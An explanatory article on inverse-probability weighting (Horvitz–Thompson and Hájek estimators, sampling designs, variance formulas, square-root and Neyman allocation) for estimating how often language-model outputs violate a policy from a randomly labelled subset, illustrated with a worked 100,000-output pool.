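# Inverse-probability weighting for estimating violation rates and loss gaps from randomly labelled model outputs

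## What is being estimated, and why label only a random subset?

Inverse-probability weighting is a method for estimating an average over a large collection when only part of it can be examined. A random rule picks the items to examine, the evaluator records each item's chance of selection, and each examined item counts in inverse proportion to that chance. Survey statisticians developed the method between the 1930s and the 1950s for studies of households, workers and farms. Content platforms and teams that evaluate language models (programs that generate text in reply to a prompt) now face a similar problem, because they want to know how often outputs break a rule but have far more outputs than anyone can read.

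The *pool* is a fixed, finite set of existing model outputs, such as the 100,000 answers that a customer-service assistant gave in one week. A *label* is a reviewer's verdict on one output, such as 1 if the answer discloses another customer's address and 0 if it does not. A label can also be a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. An *oracle* is an expensive source whose verdicts the team treats as correct for its purpose, such as three physicians who vote on whether a medical answer is dangerous, or a stronger model with a long, careful prompt. A *score* is a cheap automatic number available for every output, such as a classifier's estimate of risk or a rating from a "judge", a language model that grades text.

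Whether a machine's opinion counts as a score or a label depends on how the team uses it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing site Pinterest in which risk scores from the site's safety models affect only which items enter the sample. The labels come from a separate language model, which the team checks against expert verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes two extremes as simple baselines. One averages the human labels and ignores the judge, and the other averages the judge's verdicts and treats the result as the model's failure rate. The second is cheap, but any systematic error in the judge's verdicts carries over into the estimate.

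The *violation rate* is the share of outputs in the pool that break a stated rule. An evaluator can count each output once or count it as often as people saw it. Suppose a help page has 1,000 generated answers, five of which break a rule. The rate per output is 0.5%. If the page recorded 20,000 views and one bad answer drew 5,000 of them, the rate per view is at least 25%. Meta publishes the per-view rate for Facebook and Instagram, reasoning that a post can go up once and reach a million people or nobody. This assumes that harm is proportional to views. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* introduced a similar figure for video. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures violations, uses the same formula for both rates. Each video gets a share of the total, equal for a rate per upload or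 proportional to its views for a rate per view, and the rate is the sum of the violating videos' shares. In a private chat, where one person reads each answer once, the two rates are equal.

The *loss gap* is the average loss of one model minus that of another on the same inputs. If two versions of a coding assistant attempt the same 5,000 tasks and fail 12% and 10% of them, the gap is 2 percentage points. Like the violation rate, the loss gap is an average over a fixed pool, but it averages the difference between two losses on each input instead of a single verdict.

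### An example pool

Suppose a team has a pool of 100,000 outputs and has sorted them into three bands by a classifier's risk score.

| Score band | Outputs | Violations | Rate in band | Share of all violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 53% |
| Middle | 9,000 | 180 | 2% | 32% |
| Low | 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% | 16% |
| Whole pool | 100,000 | 570 | 0.57% | 100% |

The true violation rate is 0.57%. The team can see the scores and the sizes of the bands, but has to label an output to find out whether it is a violation. At two minutes per output, labelling everything would take over 3,300 hours. The budget is 2,000 labels, or about 67 hours.

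The score in this pool is fairly good, since the high band has 300 times the violation rate of the low band. But nearly half of the violations lie outside the high band, because the other two bands are much larger.

### Why easy samples mislead

The easiest outputs to label are usually the ones someone has already noticed. Suppose the team labels 2,000 outputs in descending order of score, which covers the whole high band and 1,000 outputs from the middle one. If 2% of those 1,000 are violations, as is usual for the middle band, the team finds about 320 violations in total, a rate of 16%. That rate is correct for the 2,000 labelled outputs, but it is 28 times the rate in the pool.

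More labels of the same kind help only partly. With 10,000 labels, the team could cover both upper bands completely and find 480 violations. That is 4.8% of the labelled outputs and 0.48% of the whole pool. The second figure is close to the true rate, but it is only a lower limit because it assumes the low band has no violations. If the low band had held 900 violations instead of 90, the true rate would have been 1.38%, but the labels would have been the same because none of them came from that band.

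User reports have the same defect, though it is less visible. Nobody knows the chance that a given violation will be reported. Dobi and colleagues list several reasons why reports are incomplete: many harms go unreported, some users do not report content they were looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports to monitor. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violating views correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in deployed language models, where a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention often decides which conversations a human grades. The paper tests the effect on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models in which users graded every response, so estimates from a subset can be compared with the result from the full data. Without a proper random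 design, a moderate bias persisted as the labelling budget grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Larger samples can make these intervals miss the true value more often, because they narrow around a biased estimate.

The best-known case is from 1936, when the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, posted questionnaires about the presidential election to ten million people taken from telephone directories, lists of car owners and voter registers. According to *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling* (Kalton, 2023), two million replied and gave Alf Landon 57% of the vote, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61%. Both the lists and the people who replied leaned towards the well-off. Two statisticians later reweighted the replies by how respondents said they had voted in 1932. The new estimate had the right winner but still fell far short of Roosevelt's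 actual share. Correcting a sample afterwards can evidently help, but only as far as we have guessed what drove the selection.

When the chances are known, the repair works much better. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a diagnostic model that catches 75% of positive cases. The labelled cases alone gave an estimate of 63% when labels were more likely near the model's decision boundary, and 85% when they were more likely for clear-cut cases. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of having a label brought both estimates back to 75%, though they varied more between simulations. The researchers had set those chances themselves, which is rarely the case when labels were not collected for the evaluation. They then considered a hospital where a model advises doctors to skip laboratory tests with predictable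 results, so that the easy cases lose their labels and the model appears to get worse. They proposed withholding the advice at random, with a probability they chose, so that every test kept a known chance of producing a result.

### Fixed labels and a random draw

An evaluator with a stored pool can do this from the start, and let a random number generator choose which outputs to label. The rule for choosing outputs is the *sampling design*, and an output's chance of being labelled under that rule is its *inclusion probability*. The simplest design gives every output the same chance, here 2,000 in 100,000, or 2%.

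The reasoning behind this design, called *design-based*, treats the labels as fixed and only the draw as random. Output 48,112 either discloses an address or does not, whether or not anyone labels it. One draw of 2,000 outputs might contain 8 violations, giving an estimated rate of 0.40%, and another might contain 15, giving 0.75%. The average count over all possible draws is 11.4, which gives the true rate of 0.57%. The estimate is called *unbiased* because its average over all possible draws equals the true rate, although any single estimate can be too high or too low.

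This argument requires the models' predictions and the context they see to stay the same across draws. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which estimates the error counts of language models on a money-laundering benchmark from a sample, states this condition explicitly. If the choice of sample changes what a model sees, and therefore its answers, the labels are no longer fixed and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument doesn't assume anything about how the language model writes, whether its violations come in clusters, or whether the classifier's score is any good.

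Kalton's general conditions are a complete list of the pool, a known and non-zero selection chance for every item on it, a response for every item drawn, and an analysis that weights for unequal chances. The top-of-the-list sample above fails the second condition because 90,000 outputs had no chance of selection. Surveys of people seldom meet these conditions in full, since lists miss households and some people refuse to answer. A team with a complete log of outputs can meet them more easily, though its reviewers can still make mistakes or leave items unfinished.

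A uniform draw meets the conditions but is a poor use of 2,000 labels here. By Liu's rule of thumb, keeping the relative error within 20% takes roughly 100 positive labels, which at a rate of 0.57% would mean labelling about 17,500 outputs. Outputs are therefore sampled with unequal chances, so that more labels go where a risk score predicts violations, and weights correct for the imbalance. A bad risk score then makes the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the score in a simulated population, the bias stayed under 0.3% of the true rate, while the confidence intervals became 27% wider under moderate degradation and 63% wider under severe degradation.

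### Inference from a statistical model

The alternative is to rely on assumptions about how the labels arise. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats each run of a language model as an independent trial with some chance of failure, and extrapolates from the observed failures to sustained use. Another approach predicts the missing labels from the scores and averages the predictions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that this is valid only if the prediction model has the right form, whereas an investigator who decides which outputs get human ratings knows the selection probabilities because they set them.

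Jerzy Neyman made essentially this objection in 1934. To keep a representative part of the 1921 Italian census, the statisticians Gini and Galvani had chosen 29 of 214 districts by hand so that the averages of seven known characteristics matched those of the country. On other characteristics the agreement was often poor. Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* showed that their estimate depended on a straight-line relation between the known characteristics and the unknown one, which nobody could verify without a much larger enquiry. In a toy example, he made the relation progressively less straight. For one of his samples, the error of their estimate grew from 0 to 2.14, while the error of an estimate that did not use the relation stayed at 0.08. He conceded that one could construct examples in which their estimate came closer. He argued for random selection because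 only it would show how often the method would err, "irrespectively of the unknown properties of the population studied".

In 1926 an international commission accepted hand-picked and random samples on equal terms. After Neyman's paper, most national statistical offices favoured random samples. Neyman also dropped the requirement that every unit have the same chance of selection, and derived how to divide a sample among groups, not knowing that Tchuprow had published that result in 1923. In 1943 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, of the US Census Bureau, built a theory of sampling in which a cluster's chance of selection is proportional to its size. Hansen and Hurwitz (1949), in *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling*, worked out which chances give the least variance for a fixed cost. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson gave a general treatment of samples drawn with unequal chances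 and without replacement. The estimator that weights each unit by the inverse of its inclusion probability is named after them, although Narain had proposed it in 1951, according to the history in *Sample survey theory and methods*.

In the 1970s Richard Royall and others argued again for inference from models. Their argument has some force, because a good statistical model can give more precise estimates and can answer questions about cases that could not have been sampled. Kalton distinguishes *model-dependent* estimates, which are wrong if the model is wrong, from *model-assisted* ones, in which a model helps to plan the sample or sharpen the result while the random draw still protects against bias. For violation rates, model-assisted estimates seem the better default, since an evaluator with a stored pool can easily sample from it at random.

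### The pool's rate and the long-run rate

The 0.57% describes 100,000 particular outputs. A developer may care more about the system's long-run rate, the probability that its next output breaks the rule. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates a similar quantity, the probability that a language model fails on an input drawn at random from a specified distribution. A finite log can't give that probability exactly, partly because the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next.

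If the pool's outputs are independent draws from a stable process, the extra uncertainty about the long-run rate is easy to compute. Labelling all 100,000 outputs would leave no sampling error about the pool, but the estimate of the long-run rate would still have a standard error (the typical size of the error over repetitions) of √(0.0057 × 0.9943 / 100,000), or about 0.024 percentage points. This adds little to the error from a uniform sample of 2,000 labels. The standard error is about 0.167 points for the pool's rate and 0.168 for the long-run rate, because the squares of the two standard errors add. The extra uncertainty matters more when the design is very precise or the pool is small. For a pool of 5,000 outputs with the same rate, it alone would be about 0.11 points.

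Drawing the sample at random does not make the assumptions of independence and stability true, however. If a single persistent user accounts for many of the violations, or next month's users ask for different things, the uncertainty about the long-run rate is larger than 0.024 points, by an amount the team may not be able to estimate from the log. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the general point that more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative profile of use or a mistaken assumption of independence. A team that needs a figure for next month's traffic can draw a new sample from next month's log.

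## Why does dividing by the chance of being labelled remove the bias?

Suppose the team with the example pool labels a random 20% of the high band, 10% of the middle band and 1% of the low band. This uses the whole budget of 2,000 labels (200, 900 and 900). On average, the team will find about 79 violations: 60 in the high band, 18 in the middle band and 0.9 in the low band. Violations then make up 3.9% of the labelled outputs, about seven times the true rate of 0.57%, because the team labelled a larger share of the outputs in the bands where it expected violations.

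The weights correct this by counting a violation from the high band as 1/0.20 = 5, one from the middle band as 10 and one from the low band as 100. On average, the weighted totals are 60 × 5 = 300, 18 × 10 = 180 and 0.9 × 100 = 90, which are the true numbers of violations in the bands. Together they make 570 in 100,000, or 0.57%. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, describe the weight as the number of population units that a sampled unit represents.

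### The estimator and its proof

Let N be the number of outputs in the pool and yᵢ the label of output i. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the team labels output i and 0 if it does not, and let πᵢ be the inclusion probability. The estimator in Horvitz and Thompson (1952), *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, applied to an average, is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ Iᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the whole pool, but outputs without a label drop out because their Iᵢ is 0. The labels are fixed, so only the indicators Iᵢ are random. Each is 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its expectation, E[Iᵢ], is πᵢ. Therefore

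E[estimate] = (1/N) × Σ E[Iᵢ] yᵢ / πᵢ = (1/N) × Σ πᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ

which is the true average of the pool. The probabilities cancel output by output, so it makes no difference how unequal they are. The proof doesn't need the draws to be independent either, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms depend on each other. And yᵢ can be any number, so the argument covers losses as well as verdicts of 0 or 1.

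An unbiased estimator can still be far off in any single draw. Suppose a pool has two outputs, and one of them is a violation with an inclusion probability of 0.5. If the team labels the violation, the estimate is (1/2) × (1/0.5) = 100%. If it doesn't, the estimate is 0%. The estimates average to the true rate of 50%, but each one is off by 50 percentage points.

### Three ways to break the cancellation

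Every output with a non-zero label needs an inclusion probability above zero. An output that cannot be selected never appears in the sum, so weighting cannot correct for its absence. Dagdoug and Haziza mention two common causes of zero inclusion probabilities in surveys: lists that omit part of the population, such as households without internet access in a web survey, and cut-off sampling, which deliberately excludes units beyond some threshold. If our team skipped the low band, its estimates would average 0.48%, the same figure it would get by labelling every output in both upper bands.

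Outputs without a score can also end up with no chance of being labelled. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues prevent this by giving unscored items the day's median score and adding a small constant to the score term in every sampling weight, so that everything in the day's log has some chance of being sampled. A team can safely leave an output out of the sampling only if its label is certain to be zero, such as an empty reply under a rule against disclosing addresses. Even then, leaving it out is safe only for estimating the violation rate. An estimate of the share of harmless outputs would miss the empty replies, each of which counts as 1 in that calculation.

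The team also has to know each output's true chance of being labelled, πᵢ. If it divides by some other figure qᵢ, the output contributes yᵢ × πᵢ/qᵢ on average instead of yᵢ. This mistake is easy to make when sampling has several steps. Suppose a team labels a random 2% of the pool on Monday, independently draws another 2% of the same pool on Tuesday, and merges the batches without duplicates. An output's chance of being in the merged set is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, so dividing by 2% would nearly double the estimate. Without a record of the two rates and how the draws were made, nobody can work out the right chance afterwards.

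Finally, whether an output gets a label must not depend on what the label would be, except through information that the team has recorded and used to set the probability. Suppose the team draws 2% of the pool at random, but its reviewers give up on difficult outputs, finishing 90% of the harmless ones and only 60% of the violations. A violation's real chance of getting a label is then 1.2%, and the estimates average 0.34%. More careful records of the draw wouldn't help, because the right probability for each output depends on what its label would be. A risk score doesn't cause this problem, however closely it tracks violations, because the team knows the score before the draw and computes the probability from it.

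### Common sampling designs

A sampling design determines each output's chance of being labelled, how many labels the team will have to pay for, and the *joint inclusion probability* πᵢⱼ, the chance that the team labels both output i and output j. The joint probabilities affect precision. The entries below for independent flips, simple random samples and stratified samples follow Dagdoug and Haziza.

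| Design | How the team draws | πᵢ | πᵢⱼ | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | One coin flip per output, all at the same rate π | π | π² | Random |
| Poisson | One coin flip per output, each at its own rate | πᵢ | πᵢ πⱼ | Random |
| Simple random sample | n outputs, every set of n equally likely | n/N | n(n−1) / (N(N−1)) | n |
| Stratified | A simple random sample of nₕ from the Nₕ outputs in each group h | nₕ/Nₕ | Same group: nₕ(nₕ−1) / (Nₕ(Nₕ−1)); different groups: πᵢ πⱼ | Sum of the nₕ |
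| With replacement | m independent draws, each picking output i with chance pᵢ | Use m pᵢ, the expected number of draws | Not needed | At most m |
| Weighted reservoir | The m smallest random keys in a stream | About 1 − exp(−wᵢ τ) | Approximate | m |

Independent coin flips are the easiest to implement because the decision about one output requires no information about the rest, but the number of labels varies. At a rate of 2%, our pool gives 2,000 labels on average with a standard deviation of 44, so the total is usually between about 1,910 and 2,090. A simple random sample fixes the total. A stratified sample also fixes the number in each *stratum*, a group of outputs that share a sampling rate, so the 20% rate in the example above always gives exactly 200 labels in the high band.

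Teams that care about views often want each answer's chance of being labelled (its inclusion probability) to be proportional to its views. The help page in the earlier example had 1,000 answers and 20,000 views, 5,000 of which went to one bad answer. If the team assigned 100 labels in proportion to views, that answer would need a probability of 100 × 5,000/20,000 = 25, which is impossible. *Exponential inequalities for sampling designs* (2020) gives the standard remedy: set any value above 1 to 1 and recompute the rest. The team always labels the popular answer and spreads the other 99 labels over the remaining 15,000 views. An answer with 15 views then has a 9.9% chance of being labelled, provided no other answer's computed probability exceeds 1.

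Drawing with replacement avoids inclusion probabilities above 1. The team makes m separate draws, each of which picks output i with probability pᵢ, and averages yᵢ/(N pᵢ) over the draws to get the *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator*. An output drawn three times counts three times but needs only one label. *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014) covers sampling with and without replacement in one formula, which uses the expected number of draws instead of the inclusion probability. The m values are independent and each is unbiased, so the team can compute the standard error directly from their spread. But repeated draws add less information than new outputs, and in the help-page example the popular answer would come up about 25 times in 100 draws. Dobi and colleagues found that the two kinds of sampling gave similar estimates in large populations, with slightly less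 variance without replacement.

### Streams and approximate probabilities

A team that samples from a live log doesn't know in advance how many outputs will arrive. *Reservoir sampling* handles this by keeping at most m outputs and replacing some as new ones come in. In the version that Dobi and colleagues describe, each output has a sampling weight wᵢ, which sets how strongly the system favours it and is different from the inverse-probability weight 1/πᵢ. For each output, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes the key −ln(U)/wᵢ. It keeps the m outputs with the smallest keys, so an output with a larger wᵢ is more likely to be kept.

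For a cut-off τ fixed in advance, the chance that a key falls below it is exactly 1 − exp(−wᵢ τ). Pinterest stores the m-th smallest key and uses it as τ. The formula is then an approximation, because that key depends on the random numbers.

The inclusion probabilities are also not proportional to the weights wᵢ. Suppose three outputs have sampling weights 2, 1 and 1, and the team draws two of them one after the other without replacement. The output with weight 2 is drawn first with probability 1/2 and second with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so its inclusion probability is 5/6. Each of the other two has an inclusion probability of 7/12. Proportional probabilities would be 1 for the first output and 1/2 for each of the others. For this reason, *Communication-Efficient (Weighted) Reservoir Sampling from Fully Distributed Data Streams* (2019) treats successive weighted draws and sampling with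 inclusion probabilities proportional to weight as separate definitions of weighted sampling.

In our pool, with a reservoir of 2,000, sampling weights of 20, 10 and 1 for the three bands give selection chances of about 18.7%, 9.8% and 1.03%, rather than 20%, 10% and 1%. A team that divided by 20% in the high band would understate that band's violations by about 6%. Dobi and colleagues also give an approximation for small sampling fractions, πᵢ ≈ wᵢ/Σw, but this is the chance of selection in a single draw, so for a sample of m outputs it needs to be multiplied by m. The missing factor cancels in the ratio estimates that Pinterest computes, but it would make a Horvitz–Thompson estimate m times too large.

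Other stream methods avoid the approximation. *Stream sampling for variance-optimal estimation of subset sums* (2008) stores an adjusted weight with every output in the reservoir. Adding up the adjusted weights of the sampled outputs in any subset gives an unbiased estimate of that subset's total weight. If the original weights are views, the adjusted weights of the sampled violations add up to an estimate of the total views of all violating outputs. *Weighted Reservoir Sampling With Replacement from Data Streams* (Meligrana and Fazzone, 2024) gives a one-pass method for sampling with replacement. Each draw picks an output with probability equal to its share of the total weight, so the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator applies.

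### How much the estimate varies

The variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, depends on how the indicators move together. The covariance of Iᵢ and Iⱼ is πᵢⱼ − πᵢ πⱼ, and the variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances. With πᵢᵢ defined as πᵢ, this gives

variance = (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢ πⱼ) × (yᵢ/πᵢ) × (yⱼ/πⱼ)

When the team flips a separate coin for each output, πᵢⱼ = πᵢ πⱼ for every pair of different outputs. Only the terms with i = j survive:

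variance = (1/N²) × Σ yᵢ² (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ

In the example pool with π = 0.02 for every output, each of the 570 violations adds 0.98/0.02 = 49 to the sum, and the harmless outputs add nothing. The standard error is √(570 × 49)/100,000, or about 0.167 percentage points, as before. Each of the roughly 11 violations the team finds raises the estimate by 50/100,000, or 0.05 percentage points.

The team can't compute this figure directly, because it doesn't know that there are 570 violations. But the variance is itself a sum over the pool, so the same device works again: add up the terms for the labelled outputs and divide each by the chance of observing it. For independent flips, the estimated variance is

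(1/N²) × Σ yᵢ² (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ² over the labelled outputs

and it is unbiased. With 11 violations, the team would report a rate of 0.55% with an estimated standard error of 0.164 points. With 8 violations it would report 0.40% and 0.140 points.

For other designs, the team estimates the variance by adding up a term for each pair of labelled outputs, divided by πᵢⱼ, the pair's chance of being selected together, so this chance must be positive for every pair in the pool. Most standard designs meet this condition; Dagdoug and Haziza name systematic sampling as the notable exception. If the team picks a random start and then labels every 50th output, each output has a 1/50 chance of being labelled and the estimated rate is unbiased. But two neighbouring outputs never appear in the same sample, so the team cannot get an unbiased estimate of the variance from a single sample.

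In *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization*, Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026) use the same weights to estimate an average over pairs, as in ranking. They show that sampling pairs directly, with well-chosen probabilities, gives less variance than sampling single items and pairing them up.

For designs with a fixed number of labels there is an equivalent formula, due to Yates and Grundy:

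variance = (1/N²) × Σ (πᵢ πⱼ − πᵢⱼ) × (yᵢ/πᵢ − yⱼ/πⱼ)², summed once over each pair

The error disappears if yᵢ/πᵢ is the same for every output. The corresponding estimate from the sample can't be negative as long as πᵢⱼ never exceeds πᵢ πⱼ, according to *Sampling Designs on Finite Populations with Spreading Control Parameters* (2017).

### When the number of labels is random

Suppose the team instead wants the share of outputs that do *not* break the rule, and uses the same coin flips at 2%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is unbiased for the true share of 99.43%, but 99,430 outputs contribute to its variance instead of 570. The standard error is √(99,430 × 49)/100,000, or 2.2 percentage points, about 13 times the standard error for the violation rate.

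The same labels should tell us equally much about both shares, since the shares add up to 100%, but the estimates also depend on how many outputs happen to be labelled. Suppose the flips select 2,044 outputs, one standard deviation more than expected, and 11 of them are violations. The estimated violation rate is 11 × 50/100,000 = 0.55%, and the estimated non-violation rate is 2,033 × 50/100,000 = 101.65%. The shares in the sample itself are 11/2,044 = 0.538% and 2,033/2,044 = 99.46%. Both estimates exceed these shares by the same proportion, 2.2%, purely because the sample is larger than expected. An error of 2.2% of the rate is trivial when the rate is near zero, but when the rate is near 100% it is much larger than the rest of the sampling error. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that the Horvitz–Thompson estimate can vary even if every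 unit has the same value.

Fixing the number of labels removes the problem. In a simple random sample of 2,000, both rates have a standard error of 0.167 points. The covariance between each pair of outputs is only about −0.0000002, but there are so many pairs that together they cancel the variance completely when every output has the same label.

Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, tested this in simulated populations with equal sampling rates. When the population mean was 0, coin flips and fixed-size samples had about the same error. When they shifted the mean to 2 without changing the spread, the fixed-size samples had 26% less error. The formulas predict a reduction of about 25%. Under coin flips, the estimate's variance is proportional to the mean square of the values, here 9. Under fixed-size sampling, it is proportional to the variance of the values,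 here 5, so the ratio of the errors should be √(5/9), or about 0.75.

For unequal rates, Skalnes and Oberst recommend *conditional Poisson sampling*. In its simplest form, the team flips all the coins, discards the whole sample unless it has exactly n outputs, and tries again. Discarding samples changes the inclusion probabilities, so an algorithm first adjusts the coins to produce the intended ones. In large samples, the variance is never higher than with ordinary coin flips at the same inclusion probabilities, but the gain can be small. On four datasets from an earlier study, the errors of the two designs were within 2% of each other. There is also little to gain when violations are rare, because the mean is close to zero.

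### The Hájek estimator

A team that has already flipped its coins can correct for the sample size afterwards. The *Hájek estimator* divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of the pool size:

estimate = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ), both over the labelled outputs

With equal labelling rates, this is the share among the labelled outputs. In the draw above, it gives 2,033/2,044 = 99.46% for the non-violation rate. The standard error is about 0.167 points, the same as for the violation rate, because the sample size now affects the top and bottom of the fraction together. The team can estimate the standard error with the earlier formula for independent flips, replacing yᵢ with yᵢ minus the estimate.

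The Hájek estimator is slightly biased because the expectation of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the expectations. For independent draws, Miratrix and colleagues approximate the bias as minus the covariance between the labels and the weights, divided by the expected number of labels, where the weights are scaled so that an output with the average inclusion probability has weight 1. This is zero when all outputs have the same inclusion probability. With coin flips at 20%, 10% and 1% in our three bands, the bias is about 0.0004 percentage points, and the standard error is more than 200 times as large.

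The same form is useful when the team doesn't know the denominator. Suppose it wants the violation rate among answers that give medical advice, and only a reviewer can tell which ones do. The team estimates the number of medical-advice answers and the number of those that are violations, then divides the second by the first. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use this kind of *ratio estimator* for segments of traffic whose total views the logs don't give. When the logs do give the total, they estimate only the violating views and divide by the known figure.

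A known denominator doesn't always give the better estimate, though. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) compares the two estimators on financial data where the total weight is known exactly. Horvitz–Thompson's average error was roughly twice Hájek's, but its confidence intervals were more reliable. In Hong Kong, with 5% of the data retained, they contained the true value 91.5% of the time, against 84.9% for Hájek's. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) describes Horvitz–Thompson as rarely a good choice in practice because it is unstable in small samples.

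That seems too harsh for rare violations in a pool of known size. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, explains the Hájek estimator as a correction to Horvitz–Thompson that cancels part of its random error. To a close approximation, the correction divides the sum of the weights by N, subtracts 1, multiplies the result by the estimated violation rate, and subtracts that product from the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The estimated violation rate is the best possible multiplier when every output has the same chance of being labelled, but it can be too large when the chances differ. For coin flips at 20%, 10% and 1% in our pool, the best multiplier would be about 0.0013, but Hájek uses the violation rate, 0.0057, and its standard error is 0.7% higher than that of Horvitz–Thompson. This small increase is worth accepting because Hájek's estimated rates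 of violation and non-violation add up to 100% in every sample.

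## Which outputs should be labelled more often?

The labelling rates of 20%, 10% and 1% in the example pool were guesses. Any positive rates give an unbiased estimate, so the team can look for the rates that minimise the standard error for its 2,000 labels. In an account of sampling at YouTube, Liu derives these rates from the classifier's score.

### The square-root rule

Liu uses draws with replacement, as in the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. A draw that picks output i, with probability pᵢ, gives the estimate yᵢaᵢ/pᵢ, where aᵢ is 1/N for a rate per output or the output's share of all views for a rate per view. With labels of 0 or 1 and a true rate of μ, the variance of a single draw's estimate is

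Σ yᵢ aᵢ²/pᵢ − μ²

If the score were perfect, the team could draw only violations, each with probability aᵢ/μ. Every draw would then give exactly μ, so the variance would be zero. But to set these probabilities, the team would need to know μ, which is the quantity it is trying to estimate.

With an imperfect score, the team knows at best how likely each output is to be a violation. Call this probability gᵢ. It is *calibrated* if it matches the actual frequencies, so that 2% of the outputs with gᵢ = 0.02 are violations. The team replaces the unknown yᵢ with gᵢ and minimises

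Σ gᵢ aᵢ²/pᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢ = 1

The usual method for a minimum under a constraint is to add the constraint multiplied by a constant λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative for each pᵢ to zero:

−gᵢ aᵢ²/pᵢ² + λ = 0, so pᵢ = aᵢ √gᵢ / √λ

An output's chance of being drawn should therefore be proportional to its share of the total times the square root of its violation probability gᵢ. If independent coin flips decide which outputs are labelled, and the goal is to estimate a rate per output, the same steps give an inclusion probability πᵢ proportional to √gᵢ.

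The square root appears because extra labels have diminishing returns. With coin flips, an output's expected contribution to the variance is proportional to gᵢ/πᵢ, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the rate. Raising πᵢ a little reduces this contribution by gᵢ/πᵢ² per extra label. If this reduction were larger in one band than in another, the team could lower the variance by moving labels to the first band. The reductions are equal when πᵢ is proportional to √gᵢ, so an output that is four times as likely to be a violation needs only twice the labelling rate.

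Outputs in the example pool have violation probabilities of 30%, 2% or 0.1%, and the square roots of these are in the ratio 17.3 to 4.5 to 1. With 2,000 labels in total, labelling rates in that ratio are 23.5%, 6.1% and 1.36%, which give about 235, 545 and 1,220 labels. The standard error is 0.102 percentage points when coin flips at these rates decide which outputs are labelled, compared with 0.167 for uniform sampling.

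The number of violations found is a poor guide to precision. Suppose the team made the rates proportional to the probabilities themselves. The high band would then need a rate of 105%, so the team would label all of it and divide the other 1,000 labels into about 667 for the middle band and 333 for the low one. It would find about 314 violations on average, compared with 82 under the square-root rule. But the standard error would be 0.163 points, hardly better than uniform sampling, because a violation from the low band would count as 270 and only about one sample in three would contain one.

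Some labels cost more than others. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) minimises the same kind of sum when label i costs cᵢ and no rate may exceed 1. The best rate is then proportional to √(gᵢ/cᵢ), up to the cap. An answer that takes a reviewer eight minutes should have half the rate of an equally risky answer that takes two.

### Neyman allocation

A stratified sample fixes the number of labels in each band, which changes the problem slightly. Let band h contain Nₕ outputs and receive nₕ labels, and let Sₕ be the standard deviation of the labels in the band. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, write the variance of the estimated rate as

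variance = (1/N²) × [Σ (NₕSₕ)²/nₕ − Σ NₕSₕ²]

The second sum doesn't depend on how the team divides its labels. The first has the form Σ bₕ/nₕ, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a short Lagrange argument to show that such a sum is smallest when nₕ is proportional to √bₕ. Here that means nₕ is proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ, which is called *Neyman allocation*. For labels of 0 or 1, Sₕ is very nearly √(g(1−g)), where g is the violation rate in the band.

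| Band | Outputs Nₕ | Standard deviation Sₕ | Nₕ × Sₕ | Share of labels | Labels | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 0.458 | 458 | 10.0% | 201 | 20.1% |
| Middle | 9,000 | 0.140 | 1,260 | 27.6% | 552 | 6.1% |
| Low | 90,000 | 0.0316 | 2,845 | 62.3% | 1,247 | 1.4% |
| Total | 100,000 | | 4,563 | 100% | 2,000 | |

The low band is so large that it gets most of the labels, although it holds only 16% of the violations. The next table compares the variance under this allocation with the variance under a *proportional* allocation, which labels 2% of each band. The band columns show (NₕSₕ)²/nₕ − NₕSₕ², each band's contribution to the variance before dividing by N². The standard error is the square root of their sum, divided by N = 100,000.

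| Design | Labels (high, middle, low) | High | Middle | Low | Sum | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,000 from the whole pool | – | – | – | 27,771 | 0.167 points |
| Proportional | 20, 180, 1,800 | 10,300 | 8,645 | 4,406 | 23,350 | 0.153 points |
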